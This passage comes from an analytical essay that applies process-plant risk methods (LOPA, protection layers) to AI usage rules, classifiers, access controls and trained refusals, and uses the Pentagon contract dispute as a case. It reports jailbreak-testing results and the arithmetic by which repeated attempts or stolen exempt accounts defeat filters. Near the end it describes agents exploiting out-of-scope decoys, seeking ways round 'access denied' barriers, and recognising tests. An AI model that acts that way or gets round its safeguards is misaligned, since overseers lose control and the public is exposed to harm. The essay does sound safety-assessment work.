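| 80% | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If a worker wears the half-mask 80% of the time, assuming constant use would underestimate exposure by a factor of nearly three, and assuming no use would overestimate it by a factor of more than three. A more protective mask does little to reduce exposure for a worker who often takes it off. Average exposure is the wrong measure for a vapour that can kill within minutes, because a single lapse may be fatal.

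EPA therefore needs figures on actual use, and it has begun to ask for them. In its August 2026 draft evaluation of the solvent trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, it invited information on whether and how workplaces use protective equipment for each use of the chemical (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*, 2026). The companies that reply may be the ones with the best programmes, so unannounced visits to a random sample would provide more convincing evidence.

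### Less risk or a different defendant

A rule for another organisation is likely to lower risk when somebody can see whether people follow it and can stop the work or the supply if they don't. To show that the rule has lowered risk, somebody also has to count breaches or injuries and compare them with what happened before the rule or without it.

PEMEX's permit rule could have met the first condition. The refinery could have issued a separate permit for the acid gas pipes and withheld it until an operator was standing beside the right pipe, as the Chemical Safety Board suggests. It could then have counted the openings an operator attended. Enough of them might have justified a lower frequency for opening the wrong pipe, but the rule would still not be a protection layer in LOPA.

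LyondellBasell's reliance on a qualified crew met neither condition. If Turn2 had sent an unqualified crew the month before and nothing had gone wrong, LyondellBasell would probably never have known. A rule like this matters mainly after an accident, when lawyers use it to argue over liability.

A contractor that expects to be liable for its mistakes still has a reason to train its crew. But that incentive is limited by what the contractor can afford to pay, and LyondellBasell put its own losses at about $40 million. Liability can also discourage plants from supervising contractors, even on jobs that the plants' engineers ought to watch. James Rebitzer, an economist who worked on the study OSHA commissioned after Pasadena, argued in 1995 that plants avoided training and supervising contract workers because a court might then treat the plants as the workers' employer.

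## How much credit an AI developer's usage rules would earn

An AI developer has the same problem as the solvent maker, but with far more customers. It sells access to a system that writes, programs and answers technical questions, and it can't be present when people use the system, so it publishes usage rules that forbid certain uses. One heading in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, reads "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use". Both current versions took effect in November 2026.

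Developers also have to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Some set out their reasons in a safety case, the kind of document Cullen wanted from offshore operators. For an AI system, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a particular setting. In a safety case about misuse, a developer might claim that its safeguards keep the risk of somebody building a biological weapon with the system's help below a stated limit.

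Put in the form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), such a claim looks roughly like this:

frequency of harm = serious attempts a year × chance that the system gives useful help × chance that the help leads to harm

The first factor is the initiating event, protection layers reduce the second, and the third works like a conditional modifier. A usage rule could earn credit as a protection layer only by reducing the second factor.

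### What current safety documents count

The main safety documents mostly list measures that act on a request or on an account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users: making the model hard to misuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly includes safety training, user verification and account moderation among its examples. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and keep checking after release.

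The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI separates safety measures from acceptable-use policies most clearly. Its safety chapter suggests measures such as filtering requests and answers, training models to refuse, and releasing a model in stages. Under the code, these measures should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Acceptable-use policies appear elsewhere in the code, as an item in the model's documentation and as a place to forbid copyright infringement.

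Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves "other concerns" to the Usage Policy and to research on AI's effects on society. The two policies overlap, because the Usage Policy also bans work on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes updating the Usage Policy as the company learns how people use its models, and adjusting its assessment of risks to match. The Usage Policy is therefore partly a record of known misuse, much as a hazard study records known causes.

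None of these documents appears to report a measured effect for a usage rule. OpenAI claims no such effect for its own rules, which it calls "just one way we set clear expectations". In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company adds that it can't rely on any single category of safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI's framework may soon treat the subject differently, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

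*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effect of its safeguards. The developer pays testers to get round them, records how much effort the testers need, and estimates how many would-be misusers that effort would deter. Getting round a rule on its own takes no effort, so its estimated effect under this method would be zero.

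### A weapons rule and the seven attributes

Suppose the developer publishes a rule against using its model for help with weapons and does nothing else, so the model answers every question and nobody reads the requests. The table applies AIChE's seven attributes of a protection layer to that rule.

| Attribute | Bare rule against weapons assistance |
|---|---|
| Independence | Fails: deciding to get help with a weapon is also deciding to break the rule |
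| Functionality | Fails: it detects no request and blocks no answer |
| Integrity | Fails: nothing in its design supports a failure probability |
| Reliability | Fails: the text lasts, but it performs no action that could go on working |
| Auditability | Mostly fails: anyone can read the rule, but nobody can see who obeys it |
| Access security | Can pass: only the developer can change the text |
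| Management of change | Can pass: OpenAI, for example, lists 14 dated revisions since February 2021 |

The weapons rule clearly earns no credit as a protection layer. Like the depot's filling procedure, it does well only on the two attributes that protect the text. It is weaker than the filling procedure in other ways, because that procedure at least requires somebody to look at the gauge, while the weapons rule relies on the person planning the harm to refrain.

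At Illiopolis, one mistaken belief sent the operator to the wrong reactor and led him to ignore the rule about the air hose. With an AI developer's usage rules, a single intention to misuse the model both prompts the attempt and leads the user to break the rule. In THERP's terms, the rule's failure is completely dependent on the initiating event, so the probability that the rule fails, given a serious attempt, is 1.

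Adding more rules doesn't help. Anthropic also forbids users to bypass its guardrails or to return through another account after a ban, but someone who has already broken one of its rules has little reason to obey these.

### Fewer attempts and a defined breach

A usage rule can still reduce how many people try to get prohibited help. Suppose that without a rule, 100 users a year would ask for help with a weapon, 95 out of curiosity and five because they intend to build one. If the rule deters 57 of the curious users and none of the five, requests fall by more than half but the danger hardly changes. To earn LOPA's smallest credit, a tenfold cut in risk, the rule would have to deter nine in ten of the users who intend to build a weapon.

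Some of those people may be less determined than the example assumes. An engineer half-tempted to arm a hobby drone might stop if he learned he would lose his account. But a developer that estimates attempts from its own records has already counted this effect, just as the depot's recorded mistakes already reflect its filling procedure.

The rule's second use is to define a breach. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the revised policy explicitly covers weapon guidance and control software, weapon components and the arming of drones. A reviewer who finds a customer writing targeting code no longer has to argue about whether software counts as a weapon.

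La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that Anthropic added this detail because people had tried to use its models for such work. Anthropic already banned weapons development, so the older rule did not stop everyone. We don't know how many people it did stop, for the same reason that accident reports can't show how often a procedure works.

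Defining a breach also gives the developer grounds to act. Anthropic says it may warn users, limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone trying to plan violence. A ban can interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, but only after a person or system has noticed the breach. The credit therefore belongs to detection, decision and cut-off together, and the rule supports them much as written instructions support an alarm response.

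Exceptions to usage rules need the same care as bypasses of safeguards at a plant. OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some restrictions, and limits each exemption to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic can agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. An authorised exception is better than an unrecorded one, provided somebody checks whether the partner keeps to its limits.

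### The Pentagon dispute

A dispute in early 2026 centered on whether usage rules are real safeguards. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". The talks failed, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours.

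OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes", but argued that its arrangement protected much the same limits better. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it wrote that other developers had "relied primarily on usage policies as their primary safeguards" in national security work. OpenAI would run its models only on cloud servers, operate its own classifiers (programs that check requests and answers), and involve employees with security clearances. The company said this would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed its limits.

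Keeping the model off drones and other devices in the field is close to an engineered control, because a weapon that loses its connection also loses the model, though a weapon with a dependable data link might not be affected. Unlike a contract clause, a classifier on OpenAI's own servers can in principle have a tested failure rate.

Amodei disagreed in a leaked internal memo. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he called such technical layers in military work "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and that a user can get past such a layer by misdescribing the data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that Amodei later apologised for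 the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

The percentages are rhetorical, but the objection is a good one. It concerns functionality, because a trip can't work if its sensor can't measure the level, however reliable its valve is. The objection applies most strongly to surveillance, where the same analysis may be lawful or unlawful depending on whose data it is. It applies much less to a request for a nerve agent recipe, where the purpose is clear from the text.

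Anthropic's position supports OpenAI's criticism on one point. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it can't see how its models are used, control them or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in sensitive operations. But if the description is accurate, Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its two limits. In its complaint, quoted by Lawfare, the company said its Usage Policy "has always conveyed its view" on the uses those limits cover. A rule can do little more than that when the developer can't monitor or control how its models are used.

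OpenAI's safeguards were also less settled than its statement suggested. The Decoder reports that days after the announcement, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance on 2 March, but lawyers worried that words such as "deliberate" left room for incidental surveillance. Neither company has published a test showing how often its arrangement would catch a forbidden use, so an assessor could not give either company credit on the public evidence. OpenAI's arrangement could earn some credit later if tests showed that its classifiers can detect forbidden uses.

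### Mistaken workers and determined users

The comparison with a plant has limits, and some of them strengthen the case against usage rules. When plant workers break a procedure, it is mostly by mistake. Even an operator who skips the dip on purpose wants the transfer to go well, and would stop if he believed the gauge was stuck. Someone misusing an AI model wants the outcome that the rule forbids. Clearer wording, better training and supervision by colleagues reduce mistakes and shortcuts, but do little to stop someone who understands the rule and rejects it.

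The number of users also matters. If 100 million people use a system and one in a million wants a weapon, 100 people want one. Even 99.9999% compliance would therefore not be enough, and no plant procedure comes near that level. Many users also reach the model through another company's product and may never have seen the developer's rules, although Anthropic applies its policy to them too.

A developer running a model on its own servers can keep and search the requests, subject to its privacy promises, whereas the depot can't film every transfer. The developer still usually can't see the user's purpose or what the user does next. It loses its advantage over the depot when the model runs on a classified network or on a computer the user owns.

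The arithmetic is also doubtful for any of these safeguards, because LOPA assumes that a protection fails more or less at random. If a filter blocks nine bad requests in ten at random, somebody who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A user who learns from each refusal should do better, so a single failure probability per request is little help in estimating the chance of stopping a determined person.

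LOPA also treats the frequency of the initiating event as separate from the layers. A weak trip doesn't make a gauge stick more often, but people who want to misuse AI look for the weakest system and tell each other when they find one, so a safeguard's failure rate can change how many people try to get past it.

THERP's tables rest on thin data, but analysts at least share them. AI developers have no agreed table of failure rates for refusals, account reviews or usage rules, and they replace their models so often that last year's tests may not apply. A depot can stage 30 alarms to test how its operators respond, and a developer can hire people to attack its filters, but nobody can stage a test of whether a usage rule would dissuade someone who has sincerely decided to build a weapon.

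A usage rule deserves less credit because some users intend to break it and because there are so many users. Any precise figure is doubtful, including a favorable one for a technical safeguard, because users adapt and data are missing. That doubt doesn't justify giving the rule more credit, since the finding that it detects and stops nothing doesn't depend on a failure rate.

A developer could measure part of a rule's effect on casual users. It could show a short reminder of the weapons rule to a random half of the people whose requests come close to breaking it, then compare how many in each half go on to break it. The experiment would reveal very little about the rare person with a serious plan, but it would replace guesswork about everyone else.

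### The honest business customer

Usage rules are most likely to work when the customer is a business that doesn't want to cause harm. A lender or a clinic could lose its contract and its reputation, and the developer knows who it is. Its failures come mostly from misunderstanding, haste and neglect, so data on human error apply to it far better than to somebody building a weapon.

OpenAI used to review customers' applications before they could launch. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval, and in November it dropped the registration requirement and turned to monitoring. In a process plant, this would be like replacing a permit with an audit. OpenAI's newest rules again require prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for companies that give others direct access to its models.

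Anthropic sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding on a loan or recommending a medical treatment. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI likewise forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year with an AI system that gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten misses 20. If the same reviewer is too busy on half the days and approves everything unread, 110 errors get through, and the files look the same whether or not the reviewer read the cases. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first is also less independent, like a checker who has read the first operator's figures.

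The lender could do better by turning the rule into a performance requirement. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the model's, and a manager would plant known errors in the queue. As with alarm drills, the lender's tests would support a credit of ten if reviewers caught about 30 planted errors without a miss. No developer seems to have published figures on how many business customers carry out these reviews, let alone how well.

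Anthropic's rules require more when its models control machinery that could injure people and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must go to a safe state if the connection fails. The equipment itself or "a controller independent of model output" must enforce limits on things like pressure, temperature and speed.

If the depot let Claude run its transfers, this rule would require something like the high-high trip, with its own sensor and valve. The risk assessment would credit the trip, not the rule, at whatever failure probability the trip's tests supported. But a manager who had planned to rely on Claude alone to monitor the level might buy the trip after reading the policy.

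## When automated enforcement makes a usage rule an engineered control

A developer can build something like the depot's trip into its own service, so that a usage rule no longer depends on the user. For example, a rule might forbid customers from using a model to write exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into a computer). The developer can enforce this rule in at least five ways.

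| Enforcement | What detects a breach | What decides | What acts | Must the user obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing | The user | The user, by refraining | Yes |
| Review after complaints | A victim or other outsider | A reviewer | Staff close the account | Yes, until somebody complains |
| Automated monitoring with bans | Software that scans the traffic | Software, sometimes with a reviewer | The account system cuts off access | Yes, until the ban |
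| Blocking classifier | A program that scores each exchange | A threshold chosen beforehand | The server withholds the answer | No, if the classifier recognises the request |
| Withheld capability | An identity check | Staff who approve access | The server offers the capability only to approved accounts | No, unless the user gets into an approved account |

Complaints are a poor way to detect violations of this rule, because the victim of a break-in rarely knows which AI system helped write the exploit. Monitoring doesn't depend on complaints, but it may act late. OpenAI's technical page *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporarily withdrawing access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business labels its end users individually, OpenAI can cut off a single user after human review and warnings. By then the user may already have the exploit, just as a trip that closes the valve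 after a tank overflows can prevent only the next spill.

The blocking classifier is the first of the five to count as an engineered control, because it can stop a request without the user's cooperation. How much credit it gets in a risk calculation is a separate question, as it was for the untested level switch.

### Sensor, logic and valve

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a blocking system that resembles a trip. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then assigns the answer to a risk category, and the system blocks the answer if the category is too dangerous. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers read GPT-6 Astra's activations, the numbers it computes internally while composing an answer. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the text until a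 separate check has finished.

An assessor could treat a system like this as an engineered safeguard under five conditions:

1. The developer has specified its function. "Blocks harmful content" is too vague to test. "No user outside the access programme receives a working exploit for an unpatched flaw" says what the system must stop and for whom.
2. It still works when the model it guards has failed.
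3. Testers have attacked the whole system, and the developer reports how often it failed and how often it blocked honest work.
4. Somebody approves, records and reviews every exemption.
5. The developer repeats the tests whenever it changes the model or the filter. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to tune those classifiers again for each one.

The assessor should also ask what happens when the filter crashes. Many shut-off valves close if they lose power. OpenAI similarly advises customers who review an AI agent's actions to refuse an action when the review is unavailable.

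### What attacks on classifiers found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the best-known results. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate training examples from the list, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as they are generated. They then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single way of getting past the safeguards that works for many forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found one that got answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

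Zero successes in 3,000 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours, and a hundred people working ten hours each would put in that much time. The version tested also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and using 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week, and four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

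*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Lightweight classifiers screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones, which look at the request and the answer together. The system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of the team's own baseline. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

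A 4.4% failure rate would earn a credit of ten if real attacks resembled the automated ones. But the tests set a fairly high bar for failure. In the 2025 work, an answer counted as a failure only if it covered a minimum number of topics on a marking list, so a partial leak could count as a success for the filter.

Results for Astra are more mixed. OpenAI reports a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, in which the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a failure rate of about 17%, too high for even the smallest credit in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Some of the answers that got through may have been fairly harmless, since SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in risk. The improvement also came with more refusals of harmless requests, 4.7% against 1% for its predecessor, the equivalent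 of more needless shutdowns.

Four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added countermeasures. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them hard to find.

### What Astra's ordinary users can't get

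OpenAI not only blocked some uses of Astra's cyber skills but also limited who had full access to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore held back the most advanced uses. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used. Full access went first to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reports included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

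Withholding a capability from some Astra users is closer to locking a valve than to elimination, the top of the hierarchy of controls, because the skill is still in the model that everyone uses. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for approved defenders. The difference comes from the safeguards around the model and from what OpenAI has trained it to refuse. The tests used ordinary requests, not attempts to bypass these restrictions, so the 2.4% doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

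Restricting access to a separate model comes closer to elimination. OpenAI offers its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber only to approved users, so someone with an ordinary account cannot prompt it at all. The control is the server's access check, which is much easier to specify and test than a judgement about whether code is dangerous. The check prevents misuse of this model only, and a refused customer may find another supplier, as with the solvent.

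Holding back a model's capabilities limits what honest users can do with it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default restrictions again in November with GPT-6.2, and admits that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

### Exemptions and the air hose

Security researchers need to write exploits to find out whether a flaw matters, just as Formosa's operators sometimes had to open a valve under pressure. Exempting researchers from a usage rule is a bypass, and it raises the same questions as a bypass in a plant: who can use it, who knows they are using it, and what provides protection in the meantime.

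OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of bypass for the GPT-5.6 models. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level guardrails but kept the model's own refusals, and the model completed only 2.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and completed 95.0% of the requests.

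In exchange, OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, limits what the customer may do and requires a legal attestation. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber has more controls. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* mentions managed devices for companies and an invitation for individual researchers, and the programming interface accepts only approved internet addresses by default.

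This is much better than Illiopolis, where anyone could pick up the hose and using it left no trace. The key and the address list are engineered controls on who gets in. But once inside, an approved user is again trusted to follow a rule about what to attack, backed by monitoring, so for exempted customers the usage rule moves back from the fourth row of the table to the third.

An assessor has to count exempted traffic in the failure rate. Suppose a filter misses 1% of serious attempts, and another 2% come through accounts where it is switched off. The overall failure rate is then about 3%, as it was for the depot's trip when technicians left it bypassed 2% of the time. The filter's 2% is less stable, because somebody who knows that exempted accounts exist has a reason to steal one. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

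### Three hundred tries

A filter's probability of failure on demand (PFD) applies to a single try, but a determined person will try many times. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Tries | Filter misses 1 in 100 | Filter misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
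| 300 | 95% | 26% |

A filter with a PFD of 0.01 earns a credit of 100 in LOPA, but it reduces one person's chance of getting through at least once by about 5% if that person is willing to try 300 times.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If a filter always scores the same request the same way, somebody who repeats a refused request 300 times will get 300 refusals, while somebody who learns from each refusal should succeed sooner. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This average alone can't show how much the risk would grow with more attempts. If attempts were independent, 8.5% in 15 would become about 83% in 300, but if attacks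 nearly always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the others, it would stay close to 8.5%.

A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption altogether. The filter may miss one request in 100 until somebody finds such a jailbreak, and then nearly every request from anyone who knows the method. Two better measures are how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak and how soon the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

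*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses both. After release, its hypothetical developer keeps updating the estimate it based on testers' effort, so that it can act before the risk passes a limit. The example allows a month for this, an admittedly arbitrary figure. The length matters a good deal because everyone else could be using the method during that time. Dowell had the same worry about relief valves that stay closed until the next audit.

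Account bans limit how many times a user can try to get past a filter. Suppose the filter catches 99% of attempts and the developer closes an account after five blocked requests. A user then has about a 5% chance of success per account, and would need some 60 accounts to make 300 tries. Opening those accounts would take two hours if each required only an email address and two minutes, but most people will give up long before the sixtieth if each requires a verified identity. The ban is easy to automate, but most of the protection comes from whatever makes the next account hard to get.

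Bans do nothing about the requests the filter missed, and they also affect honest users. A security researcher could easily trigger five blocks in a morning. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and directs such users to its access programmes.

### A model trained to refuse

Developers also train the model itself to refuse, and this safeguard is hard to classify. By definition it is an engineered control, because it does not depend on a person following a rule. But it also resembles a trained operator, because the model learned to refuse from examples and a user can sometimes persuade it not to. There is also no separate sensor or valve, because the same model would both recognise the danger and cause it.

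The test results look more like those of a human operator than those of an engineered control, and OpenAI replaces the model every few months. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of one set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply memorised the test.

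Reliability can fall just as abruptly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2, with the biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

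A whole layer of protection had largely disappeared between one model and its successor, apparently by accident, and outside testers caught the loss in the weeks before the 17 November release. Because trained refusal can be lost in an upgrade, unlike the function of a steel valve when the plant buys a better pump, this case is the best evidence for retesting after every model change and for keeping a filter that works independently of the model. An assessor could give trained refusal some credit, but should test it like an alarm response, with varied and unannounced drills, and cancel the credit whenever the developer retrains the model.

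### A filter built on the same model

An easy way to build a filter is to use a second copy of the model to check whether the first copy's answer is dangerous. But both copies have the same weaknesses, so if the model fails to detect a dangerous recipe when writing it, it may also fail when checking it.

If the refusals and the filter each miss one bad request in ten, between one in 100 and one in ten will get past both, depending on how often they miss the same requests. The developer can measure this instead of estimating it with THERP's formulas, by collecting the requests that got past the refusals and counting how many the filter stops. If it stops nine in ten, the filter earns credit for a tenfold reduction, whatever it was built on.

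Developers know about the problem, and OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. An activation classifier's independence depends on whether the attack that defeats the refusal also changes the classifier's reading. These classifiers seem the least independent because they take their readings from inside the model they guard, but that location doesn't rule out independence, just as it doesn't for a gauge inside a tank.

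A filter can also have too little information. Anthropic's first output classifier evaluated answers without the request, so the user's story could not influence it. Its successor evaluates both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The depot's second operator was more effective without the first operator's figures, but this classifier works better with more information.

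### An agent told to stay within its scope

AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, including authorised attacks on a company's systems to test its defences. Their operators usually tell them which systems they may attack. Such an instruction works only if the agent follows it, so it is like an administrative control, except that it relies on a machine rather than a person.

The UK AI Security Institute gave agents this kind of instruction in an exercise with simulated networks, naming the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. It left live internet access on and switched the models' cyber classifiers off. OpenAI's review of outside evaluations attributes two of the exercise's 19 events to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another laboratory's models. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of runs, but the events are enough to show that stating the boundary didn't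 reliably keep agents within it.

Newer models do much better on some tests. Atom Heart Magazine reports that in a test with decoy targets outside the assignment, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a decoy in 49.5% of cases and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. A rate of 0.07% is in the same range as THERP's figures for a person doing a simple action in good conditions.

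It would still be rash to enter 0.0007 in a calculation, because the failure rate depends on the kind of limit the model meets. GPT-6 Astra also left similar decoys alone in every run, but in a test with low-stakes obstacles, such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way round in 19% of runs. The models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI found signs of this in 8.83% of Astra's simulated coding tasks. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use, just as an operator may look harder when the supervisor is watching.

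An instruction to work only on the systems in scope becomes an engineered control when the network lets the agent reach only those systems. OpenAI tells customers that approval for its cyber programme doesn't set up those limits, and advises them to enforce boundaries on files and networks independently of the model. An engineer can check such a boundary in an afternoon by trying to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine. The assessor would credit the boundary and treat the instruction as reducing how often the agent runs into it.
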